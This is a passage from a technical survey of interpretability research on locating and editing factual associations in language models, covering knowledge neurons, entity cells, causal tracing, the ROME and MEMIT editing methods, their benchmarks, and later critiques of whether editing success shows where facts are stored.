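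Another of Chen and colleagues' results is more favorable to the original idea. They erased neurons whose scores were both high and steady across wordings. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3, this erasure scored 0.30 for carrying over to other wordings and raised perplexity by only 9%, so even these facts apparently have some useful neurons shared across wordings. Also, all three search methods are variants of integrated gradients, so they may all tend to pick up neurons that deal with the wording.

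*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) uses this sort of inconsistency to search for where models store knowledge. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which replace each MLP layer with a set of smaller ones called experts and use only a few of them for each token. The two models in this study have 128 experts per layer and use eight per token. Bandarkar and colleagues asked difficult questions in up to 42 languages and looked for experts that the model relied on more in the languages where it answered correctly.

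In GLM-4.5-Air, Bandarkar and colleagues found about 20 such experts per question, out of 5,760. Switching these off made 48.0% of the correct answers wrong, compared with 7.3% for experts found for a different question. In Qwen3-30B-A3B the figures were 35.5% and 7.4%. These are large effects on the answers themselves, whereas Niu and colleagues mostly saw shifts in probability. But an expert is much bigger than a neuron, and the method works only for facts the model knows in some languages and not in others. The method was much less effective for questions the model answered correctly in more than 80% of the languages. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that models have alternative routes to better-known facts, which fits the redundancy that Hochman and colleagues found. They also caution that an expert may help retrieve a fact without storing it.

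### Cells for people and places

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Itay Yona, Mor Geva (who had also led the key-value study) and two co-authors looked for neurons specific to a person or thing. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that the term "grandmother cell" began as a joke, and that a real neuron famous for responding to pictures of Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

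Yona and colleagues tested seven models on 200 well-known entities. Their prompts kept the entity the same and changed what was asked about it, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they measured how far each neuron's activation was from its usual level, and then calculated

S = (mean)² / (standard deviation)

over the prompts. A high score means that the neuron responds strongly, and about equally, whatever the question. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate cell. They used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron could sometimes look steady by luck.

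The clearest results came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. For 99% of the entities, the top cell was in layers 0 to 5. Barack Obama's top cell is neuron 10941 in layer 2, and the search usually found the same neuron when his name was misspelled. The cell for Paris stayed the same when the name was written in several scripts. In the version of the model trained further to follow instructions, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same cell.

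To test whether the cells matter, Yona and colleagues multiplied a cell's activation by numbers going down to −3. At −3, a score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed this test. But a negative multiplier pushes the model's vector away from Obama, which is more than just switching the neuron off. The test therefore shows that a cell strongly and specifically influences recall, but doesn't quite show that the cell is necessary.

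They also tried activating a single cell to supply an entity that the prompt didn't name. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at that position to an average of many entities' vectors before activating the cell. They counted a success if the right answer was among the model's top five next tokens, and used only the 109 questions on which the model succeeded when given the real name. Activating the correct entity's cell succeeded on 63.3% of these questions, compared with 1.8% for another entity's cell. They chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity, which they acknowledge may make the result look better than it would with a fixed strength.

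Most of the other models gave much weaker results:

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test (of 200) | Of these, entities that passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In Llama and Mistral, both tests worked for only 5 of 200 entities. The top cells in the four models outside the Qwen family were also generally deeper and more spread out across the layers. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may be partly responsible.

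Even in Qwen2.5-7B, some cells correspond to more than one entity. Madrid shares a cell with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Troy with Helen of Troy, and Japan with the Empire of Japan. Yona and colleagues measured activations at the last word of each name, which is the same within each pair, so these cells may respond partly to the word. The shared word can't be the whole explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico have different cells.

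Entity cells differ from knowledge neurons largely because of the prompts used to find them. Dai and colleagues used different wordings of the same fact, so they found neurons that respond steadily to one fact. Yona and colleagues asked different questions about the same entity, so a neuron that responded only to questions about Obama's birthplace would have scored badly. Geva and colleagues started from the neurons rather than from a chosen fact or entity, looked for whatever text activated them, and found mostly phrases and topics.

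Yona and colleagues measured activations at the name and found their best cells in the lowest layers. Dai and colleagues measured them at the blank, where BERT has to produce the answer, and found most of their neurons in the highest layers. Both findings could be right if early neurons identify who or what the text is about and late ones favour a particular answer. In that case, neither study located the step that connects Obama to Hawaii. Meng and colleagues placed that step in the middle layers, using causal tracing on GPT models.

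## ROME, which located and edited facts in GPT

Meng, Bau and two colleagues looked for the step in GPT-2 XL that connects a subject, such as the Space Needle, to its answer, Seattle. GPT-2 XL is an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The researchers first changed activations while the model was answering, to see which ones were necessary for recalling a fact. They then changed weights, using a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), to see whether they could replace the fact. They used these experiments on recall and editing together to argue for a claim about how the model stores facts.

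### Three runs of one sentence

Causal tracing runs the same prompt through the model three times. One such prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors.
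3. In the corrupted-with-restoration run, they add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they replace the damaged vector with the one saved from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

Let P be the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run, P* its probability in the corrupted run, and P*(h) its probability when the researchers restore the vector h. Then

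total effect = P − P*

indirect effect of h = P*(h) − P*

If the three probabilities were 50%, 10% and 30%, the noise would have lowered the probability by 40 percentage points, and restoring h would have raised it by 20.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, with ten different samples of noise for each. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27% to a little over 8%, a total effect of 18.6 points. Restoring a single vector helped most in two regions: the last few layers at the prompt's last token, and the middle layers at the subject's last token. The first is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from that position. In the second, the average indirect effect peaked at layer 15, at 8.7 points, almost half the total effect. The best layer varied between statements, and when the researchers picked it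 separately for each one, restoring a vector at the subject's last token raised the average probability to 19.5%.

The vector after layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have added to it, so Meng and colleagues next tested the contributions of MLP layers and attention separately. Restoring the contribution of one MLP layer, or of attention in one layer, made almost no difference, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time, about a fifth of the model. At the subject's last token, restoring ten MLP contributions had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues infer that the decisive information builds up over several MLP layers.

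They also tested whether the MLP layers contribute to the answer at this point or are merely active. They restored a vector at the subject's last token as before, but held the later MLP contributions at that token to their values from the corrupted run. Restoring a vector from the lowest layers now had very little effect, although it had helped when the MLP layers above could respond to it. Restoring one from a higher layer worked about as well as before. So the MLP layers in between turn a recognizable name into information the answer depends on. Freezing attention in the same way had no comparable effect.

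The important token is sometimes an earlier one in the name rather than the last. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric, the vectors at "Mitsubishi" mattered rather than those at "Electric", and for Madame de Montesson the decisive word was "Madame". The results also depend on the method. Meng and colleagues tried integrated gradients, the technique behind knowledge neurons, on the same prompts and got scattered maps that picked out neither the subject's last token nor the middle MLP layers. They count this in favour of causal tracing, which seems more directly tied to the model's behaviour. But it also means that two reasonable measures of importance can pick out different parts of a model for the same fact.

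### The localized factual association hypothesis

Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed the localized factual association hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a middle MLP layer takes a vector that identifies the subject and outputs one that encodes properties the model has memorized about it. The outputs of several such layers add up at the subject's last token. Attention in higher layers then copies the sum to the end of the prompt, where the model turns it into a word.

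The hypothesis locates a fact in the MLP layers, in the middle of the model, and at the last token of the subject. The token position describes when the model uses the weights, not a place in them, because an MLP layer applies the same matrices to every token. It can help describe how the model recalls a fact, but not where the model stores it.

The hypothesis is also less specific about layers than its name suggests. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, citing earlier evidence that swapping the order of transformer layers doesn't change a model's behaviour much. If so, one can infer very little from the layer number about which fact is stored there. The hypothesis gives the same range of layers for every fact, unlike Wikidata, where the address for the capital of France leads to one statement.

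In the key-value reading of Geva and colleagues, each neuron in an MLP layer has its own key and value. ROME instead treats the layer's second matrix as a linear associative memory, like the small one that held the capitals of France and Chile. The key is the whole pattern of neuron activity entering the matrix, and the value is the whole output vector. A fact could therefore be localized in one matrix and distributed across all the numbers in it.

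### Writing a new pair into the matrix

If W is the second matrix and k is the key for the Space Needle, then Wk is the vector that the layer adds at that point. ROME finds a new matrix Ŵ that maps one key k* to a chosen value v* and changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

Assume that W already stores a large number of pairs as well as it can. With the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V, this means that W minimizes the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

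W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The new matrix should also keep this error as small as possible, but it has to satisfy Ŵk* = v* exactly. The standard way to handle such a condition is with a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ, which adds one term:

Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k*ᵀ

Subtract the first equation from the second and write C for K Kᵀ:

(Ŵ − W) C = Λ k*ᵀ

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

To find Λ, multiply both sides by k* and require the result to be v*:

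Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)

The numerator of this fraction is the desired value minus the value the matrix currently gives. The change to W is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. This makes it a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name.

The stored values V no longer appear in the equation, so the researchers didn't need a list of what GPT-2 XL stores, which nobody has. They only needed C, a summary of which keys commonly occur. They estimated it by running Wikipedia articles through the model and recording neuron activity at 100,000 tokens.

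A matrix with four numbers is enough to show what C does. Suppose the Space Needle has the key (1, 1), and Pike Place Market, which is also in Seattle, has the key (2, 0). The matrix returns (5, 15), standing for Seattle, for both of them. The aim is to make the Space Needle return (10, 5), standing for Paris, and leave the market alone. Suppose also that in ordinary text the first number of a key is usually about twice the size of the second, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

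C⁻¹k* = (1/4, 1/1) = (0.25, 1)

(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k* = 0.25 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.25

Λ = ((10, 5) − (5, 15)) / 1.25 = (5, −10) / 1.25 = (4, −8)

and the edit is

```
    W              change            new W
 2.5   2.5         1    4          3.5   6.5
 7.5   7.5    +   −2   −8     =    5.5  −0.5
```

The key (1, 1) now gives 3.5 + 6.5 = 10 and 5.5 − 0.5 = 5, which is Paris. The market's key gives (7, 11), which has moved but is still nearer to Seattle than to Paris. Without C, the same calculation would have moved the market to (10, 5) too, putting both landmarks in Paris.

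C protects the market because it directs the change towards directions that ordinary keys seldom use. The edit then has a larger effect on any subject whose key does point in those directions. The output for a key of (0, 1) shifts by (4, −8) under this edit, but would have shifted by only (2.5, −5) without C.

All four numbers in the matrix changed. In GPT-2 XL, W has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, so ROME generally alters about ten million numbers slightly to change one fact.

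Editing the real model also requires choosing k* and v*. To get the key k*, Meng and colleagues put short random texts before the subject's name, record the neuron activity at the name's last token, and average the results. They average because the activity depends somewhat on the preceding words, and an edit made with a key from a single context generalizes less well.

Choosing v* is harder because nobody knows in advance which vector would mean "is in Paris". The researchers search for one by replacing the MLP layer's output at the subject's last token with an adjustable vector, which they adjust over at most 20 steps to make "Paris" more probable after the prompt. A second term in the search penalizes any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. The weights stay fixed during the search. The formula above then changes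 W so that the layer produces the vector the search found. The whole edit takes about two seconds on one graphics processor.

The search works backwards from the wanted answer, through all the layers above the edited one. The formula also depends less on the memory hypothesis than its derivation suggests. For any matrix, it gives the smallest change, measured by its effect on typical keys, that makes the matrix map k* to v*. A successful edit therefore shows that this layer can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the old answer came from a key-value pair stored there.

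### How well the edits worked

The first test used zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a collection of factual questions. Each of the 10,000 test records has a question with the new answer to teach, a rephrased version of that question, and an unrelated question whose answer shouldn't change. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, but fine-tuning a single layer reached 99.6%. MEND, which uses a separate network to convert an example into a weight change, reached 99.4% when that network was trained on zsRE, and it handled the rephrased questions better than ROME did. The unrelated questions weren't very informative either, because GPT-2 XL scored only about 24% on them before any edit.

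Meng and colleagues therefore built a harder test, CounterFact, with 21,919 records. Its new "facts" are false, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. One record changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow. The efficacy score is the share of records in which the edited model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. The paraphrase score measures the same thing for reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score measures how often the model still assigns a higher probability to the correct answer for other subjects with the same original answer, such as the Turkish Historical Society, which is also in Ankara. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it sharply.

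These are the percentages for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of the records:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

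Plain fine-tuning taught the model the new fact but damaged many neighbouring facts. The limited version left most neighbouring facts intact but often failed when the prompt was reworded. ROME was the only method tested that did well on both rewordings and neighbouring facts, and editing knowledge neurons hardly worked at all. The test is somewhat easy to pass, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, not the most probable of all. In 22.2% of the records, GPT-2 XL already gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one before editing.

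Meng and colleagues then applied ROME at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, with generalization peaking at layer 18. Causal tracing had identified the same region, and they take this agreement as confirmation that the model stores facts there. For their main results they edited layer 18, which they describe as the centre of the MLP layers' causal effect. An early version of the paper edited layer 15 and gave the same reason. Both results are averages over many facts, and Hase and colleagues later checked whether the agreement holds for individual facts.

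Another experiment compared ROME with an edit to the attention weights in layer 33, where attention had its largest effect in causal tracing. Both methods edited GPT-2 XL to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. After the attention edit, the model did so when the prompt used nearly the same words as the edit, but its answer to "What is the Eiffel Tower?" called the tower a symbol of France. After the ROME edit, it called the tower the symbol of Rome and placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica. This is probably the best evidence that ROME does more than make the model follow certain words with "Rome".

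When edited models generated longer texts, the edits changed related details but also introduced errors. After an edit put Liberty Island in Scotland, the model listed Loch Lomond among the island's surroundings. After another edit made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. A third edit turned Marián Hossa, a Slovak ice hockey player, into a baseball player. In the model's text, he complained about his fastball, but the text also called him the first African-American in the big leagues, which was not part of the edit. Fifteen volunteers compared texts for 50 such edits and found ROME's texts much more consistent with the new fact than those from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

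Meng and colleagues note that their experiments don't cover logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and that an edited model will generate plausible details that have no basis, as in the Hossa example. ROME also changes only one fact at a time, and they present it as a tool for studying models rather than a practical way to keep them up to date.

ROME's edits work in only one direction. ROME stores a fact under its subject, so editing a fact about the Space Needle doesn't change the model's answer to a prompt for Seattle's famous landmark. That requires a second edit, with Seattle as the subject. In a knowledge graph, the same triple answers questions in either direction. Hinton's family-tree network had a similar one-way limit, and so did the models trained on Wikidata triples, which could rarely reverse them.

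### MEMIT and thousands of edits

The same group's next paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), introduced MEMIT, a method that made thousands of edits at once, instead of one, in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Applying ROME thousands of times in a row works badly because each edit protects typical keys from Wikipedia but not the edits before it.

MEMIT calculates all the changes at once. Put the new keys into the columns of a matrix K₁, and put the gap between each wanted value and the current one into the columns of R. The change to W is then

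Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT's derivation is almost the same as ROME's, except that the new pairs don't have to be matched exactly. It minimizes the errors on the new and old pairs together, so the solution is a compromise between them. The size of C, which MEMIT's users can set, determines how much the solution favours the old pairs.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (six in GPT-J), starting with the lowest, and each layer makes part of the remaining change. This fits the finding that information about the subject builds up over a range of MLP layers. Because an edited fact no longer depends on one matrix, MEMIT supports a looser kind of localization than ROME does. It still stores each fact under its subject, so its edits, like ROME's, work in only one direction.

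### Where the test facts came from

CounterFact descends from Wikidata, and the papers behind each dataset document every step.

This line of work begins with *T-REx* (2018), the collection that supplied most of LAMA's questions. It contains 11 million matches between Wikidata triples and text from the opening passages of 3.09 million Wikipedia articles. According to its abstract, researchers needed such data to train programs for tasks such as relation extraction and adding facts to knowledge bases. The abstract doesn't list testing what a language model remembers as a purpose.

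LAMA used the facts in that way, and Petroni and colleagues describe their selection as a subset of Wikidata's triples. Elazar and colleagues then built ParaRel from both datasets, starting with LAMA's sentence for each relation and taking the facts from T-REx. They added other wordings, some from those that Jiang and colleagues had generated, some from a search of Wikipedia sentences, and some they wrote themselves. Graduate students who checked a sample agreed in 95.5% of cases that the wordings were paraphrases.

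Elazar and colleagues also borrowed consistency from knowledge bases as a standard of quality. They introduce it as "a key property of KBs" and cite earlier work on detecting contradictions in knowledge bases. CounterFact's paraphrase score applies much the same standard to an edit.

Each CounterFact record uses the triple and wordings of a ParaRel entry. The new object comes from another triple with the same relation, so a university's city is replaced with another city. To find neighbours, Meng and colleagues queried Wikidata for other subjects with the same relation and original object. The record for Gazi University keeps Wikidata's identifiers, with P159 for "headquarters location", Q3640 for Ankara and Q4093 for Glasgow. The researchers therefore edit GPT to change the object, the third element of a Wikidata statement.

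CounterFact's origins affect what it can detect. Its format allows only one right answer and treats a new fact as a replacement for an old one. One record changes the twin city of Tirana to Shanghai, but a city can have several twins. A Wikidata editor would add Shanghai to the list, whereas CounterFact counts the edit as a success if Shanghai becomes more probable than the twin already recorded.

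The other dataset, zsRE, also came from knowledge bases, but by a different route. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) wanted programs to extract relations that weren't in their training data, hence "zero-shot". They turned each relation into questions. For "occupation", a question might be "What did Steve Jobs do for a living?", and the program would look for the answer in a sentence that describes him as a businessman, inventor and industrial designer. If the sentence didn't contain an answer, the program was supposed to report that there was none.

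The facts came from WikiReading, a dataset that pairs Wikidata statements with Wikipedia articles. Levy and colleagues paid crowd workers to write questions for whole relations, with a blank for the subject, instead of for individual facts. For about $1,250 they got 1,192 good question templates covering 120 relations, and filling in the blanks produced more than 30 million examples.

Nicola De Cao and colleagues first used zsRE to test knowledge editing in 2021, and Eric Mitchell and colleagues added the unrelated questions soon afterwards. The editing version left out the sentence that contained the answer, which changed zsRE from a test of whether a program could read a fact into a test of whether researchers could put one into its weights. One record pairs the question of what year the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, entered service with just the answer, 1958.

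ROME took its facts and much of its idea of success from knowledge bases, and researchers judge it by how well it imitates a change to a database. Its editing method came from the distributed tradition. Meng and colleagues cite Kohonen and Anderson for the associative memory and a 2020 paper by Bau and others for the rank-one update, which Bau's group used to change the rules by which a neural network generates images. Meng's group adapted causal tracing from work by Jesse Vig and others on gender bias in language models.

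### From "knowledge" to "associations"

Early versions of the paper were titled *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*. Later versions replace "Knowledge" with "Associations". The first abstract proposed that the two regions found by causal tracing correspond to "knowing" an abstract fact and "saying" a particular word. An early appendix, "Knowing vs. Saying Details", reported the comparison between ROME and the attention edit as a test of this distinction. The final paper keeps the experiment but describes the middle MLP layers as responsible for factual recall and the late attention layers as reading the information to predict specific words.

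"Association" is the more accurate term for what ROME changes. A matrix can associate the Space Needle with Seattle in one direction without representing the statement that the Space Needle is in Seattle or connecting that statement to its implications. The final paper still opens with the question "Where does a large language model store its facts?" and still calls its triples "knowledge tuples", so the new title was not a retreat from the idea that facts have locations.

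An AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy supported three of the paper's four authors, so at least one funder saw this research as relevant to alignment early on. The paper says the research could make models more transparent and reduce the energy needed to correct their errors. It also warns that people could use the same method to add misinformation or bias to a model.

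## Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues took the agreement between causal tracing and editing as evidence of where GPT-2 XL stores facts, but both results were averages across facts. One fact might have its largest tracing effect at layer 3 and another at layer 9, while edits to either work best at layer 6. The averages would agree on layer 6, but tracing either fact would not show where to edit it. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing one fact at a time.

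### 652 facts in GPT-J

They took 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completes correctly, so that there was some knowledge to locate. They edited nine of its 28 layers, and for each fact and layer they calculated two numbers. One is

tracing effect = (P restored − P noised) / (P clean − P noised)

where P is the probability of the right answer. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after a prompt about the Space Needle, and 0.001 once there is noise on the name. If restoring the MLP outputs around some layer brought this back up to 0.462, the tracing effect there would be 0.5.

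The other number measures the edit:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

Here P is the probability of the new, false answer, so a score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of it.

At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse on the facts that tracing located there. At most other layers it was close to zero. If facts were easiest to overwrite where tracing finds them, the correlation would be positive. Tracing places many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but both methods can still change those facts.

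Hase and colleagues also tried to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of its variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, but most of that variance probably comes from the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every other tested layer. An edit at the last layer can hardly work, because ROME changes the output at the subject's name and no attention remains to carry the change to the end of the prompt. Scores on reworded prompts are a better test in this respect. For those, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%, so tracing did a little better but was still a poor guide to where to edit.

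The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on the zsRE questions, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. To test whether facts might be so spread out that an edit at any layer affects part of each one, they repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%.

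Part of the trouble may be that the layer identified by tracing depends on how the fact is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for such experiments, reports that tracing put "Paris" at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. These are single examples, but a measure that moves by eight layers when the wording changes can't do much to guide an edit meant to work for all wordings.

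### Making the edit more like the trace

Causal tracing restores the right answer to a damaged prompt, whereas ROME inserts a wrong answer into an intact one. To test whether this difference was hiding a connection between where a fact is located and where it is best edited, Hase and colleagues devised four other editing tasks. Their example is the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which the model should complete with "Spain". They tried each task with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. The last column gives the most variance, with any of the four methods, that the tracing effect explained beyond what the choice of layer already did.

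| Task | Aim of the edit | Added by tracing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make "Sweden" more probable | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave when there was noise on the name | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more probable while there is noise on the name | 3.2 |

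Locating a fact didn't help with erasing it, though one would expect it to. Tracing results were noticeably linked to editing success only for fact forcing, and only with fine-tuning (with ROME, tracing added 0.3 points). Fact amplification has the same target and direction as fact forcing but showed no noticeable link, so the noise in fact forcing must be responsible. That makes sense, because tracing measures how far a change at some layer can make up for noise on the name, and fact forcing requires an edit to make up for the same noise. Even so, the best policy for fact forcing was to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

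Hase and colleagues still call causal tracing a reasonable localization method. They conclude that it identifies which activations carry the information while the model is answering. Their results show that this evidence about recall doesn't settle where to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) raise a similar doubt about whether localization helps with removing knowledge.

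### What a successful edit is evidence for

Researchers often end a localization study by editing the location they found, and treat the change in the model's behaviour as confirmation. But as with ROME, a successful edit shows only that the location can control the answer. It supports the claim that the fact is stored there only if edits elsewhere are less likely to succeed.

Suppose edits succeed 99% of the time where the model stores a fact and 96% of the time elsewhere. Someone who gives a layer a 20% chance of storing the fact, and sees an edit there succeed, should raise that to only 20.5%. These rates are hypothetical, but ROME scores so high almost everywhere that a real successful edit can't be much stronger evidence.

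Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer overrides what other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is arithmetically possible in a transformer, because a large enough change to one layer's contribution can outweigh the others. Hase and colleagues still found it puzzling, since they cite evidence that rearranging a transformer's layers does great damage, whereas Meng and colleagues had cited evidence that it does little.

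Studies of edited models also suggest that edits override the original fact rather than erase it. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) compared models before and after successful edits by several methods, including ROME and MEMIT. Most of the shift towards the new answer came through attention in the middle and later layers, much of it outside the weights that ROME had changed. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that some late attention components still held the original knowledge after an edit, and linked them to cases where the edit was superficial. That knowledge should not have remained if the edit had simply overwritten the stored fact.

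### Random places that work as well

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the inference on a behaviour, answering truthfully, instead of a fact. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, and the model Alpaca-7B, whose attention is divided into 1,024 units called heads.

They first repeated an experiment by Li and colleagues. For each head, they trained a probe to distinguish true answers from false ones using the head's activations, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. To each selected head's output, they added a vector pointing from the average false answer towards the average true one. The model became more truthful. The same procedure at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, which looks like good evidence that the selected heads play a special role in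 truthfulness.

But the procedure computed its edits from the same activations it had used to choose the heads. A head with a poor probe would also get a poor vector. To compare places fairly, one needs the best possible edit at each of them, and Wang and Veitch found a way to search for it. They paired true and false answers to the same question and trained the model to prefer the true one by a set margin. The training could change each layer only by adding

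(a · o) × W b

to its output, where o is the combined output of the layer's heads, W is the layer's existing output matrix, and a and b are vectors that the training adjusts. The vector b has a separate section for each head, so setting all the other sections to zero confines the edit to the chosen heads.

With no restriction on b, the trained model was far more truthful than under the earlier method and still gave informative answers. Wang and Veitch treated this as the best achievable result. Training only the 16 selected heads did about as well, and training 16 random heads often did too, including the ones that had seemed useless before. When they trained 24 random heads one at a time, five matched the unrestricted training, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

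The edits were restricted in what they wrote, but not in what they read. The strength of an edit, a · o, could depend on every head in the layer, so even the single-head edits drew on more than one head. This does little to support the original claim, though, because the random heads had the same advantage as the selected ones. Random heads probably worked because they all write into the same running total, and a well-chosen vector can steer later layers from many places.

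Truthfulness is also a broad tendency, so one might expect it to be less localized than a single fact, such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue. Wang and Veitch's example therefore doesn't show that facts can be edited equally well anywhere, and other experiments show that they can't. But it does show that an edit at a tiny, carefully chosen place can work almost perfectly even when nothing is special about that place.

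### An edit to a layer that stores nothing

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how ROME could work at a layer that has no role in recalling the fact. Take a small matrix again, and let the Space Needle have the key (1, 1) and the Colosseum the key (1, −1). The matrix returns (3, 3) for both, which we can take to mean "landmark". It contains nothing about which city either is in. Now use ROME's formula to make the Space Needle return (10, 5), standing for Paris. With these two keys, C has equal numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the edit is

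```
   W            change           new W
 3   0        3.5   3.5        6.5   3.5
 3   0    +   1     1     =    4     1
```

The Space Needle's key now gives (10, 5), and the Colosseum's key still gives (3, 3). This is a perfect edit by the usual tests, even though there was no stored city to replace.

The edit works because the two keys differ in their second number, which had no effect on the old matrix's output. Matrices in real MLP layers also discard much of their input. In GPT-2 XL, the matrix that ROME edits turns 6,400 neuron values into 1,600 outputs, so at least three quarters of the independent directions in which the neuron values can vary have no effect on the output. The values for different subjects still differ along some of those directions, and ROME can connect such a difference to an output that later layers will treat as "Paris".

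Makelov and colleagues checked that this happens in practice. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they could get nearly the same effect as a ROME edit by changing the activations along a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that the original matrix ignores, the rewrite scores fell below 0.001. In another experiment, a change along one direction could make the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but copying the layer's entire activity from a sentence about the Colosseum had almost no effect. If the layer normally supplied the city, copying all of its activity should have worked at least as well.

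They don't count this against ROME as an editing method, since an edit is supposed to change the model. But they object to inferring from ROME's success that the layer had stored the fact.

### Locking and isolating layers

Hochman and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on a two-step search that found several routes to the same fact in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

1. Locking: they take the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after some layer and copy them into all higher layers, so that no later layer can change them. They look for the lowest layer at which the model still answers "German".
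2. Isolation: using the Bill Gates test described earlier, they skip as many of the layers below that point as they can, one jump at a time.

In their illustration, jumping from the input to layer 5 produces the answer for Gates, "English". A jump to layer 4 works, and so does a second jump from there to layer 8. The remaining layers form a path, and none of them can be dropped.

The paths ended on average at layer 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen (counting from zero). At least one layer was unnecessary in 33.1% of Llama's paths and 78.6% of Qwen's. When Hochman and colleagues let the search run to the top of the model, it usually found a second path, which ended on average at layer 13.93 in Llama and 18.06 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, they could join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer. Their search takes the largest skip at each step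 and doesn't try every combination, so it may well have missed other paths.

One proposed explanation for the mismatch between tracing and editing is that recalling a fact takes several steps. An edit can succeed by interfering with any necessary step, even if the knowledge comes from a different one.

If so, edits should do worse at layers that aren't on a fact's path. Hochman and colleagues ran no edits, but other results allow a rough test, and they don't fit the explanation very well. ROME's average score in GPT-J was above 96% even at layer 25 of 28, while most paths in Llama end in the first third of the model. GPT-J may have longer paths. But *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) makes its ROME edits at layer 20 by default in Llama 3.1 8B itself, which would be a strange choice if edits worked only at necessary layers.

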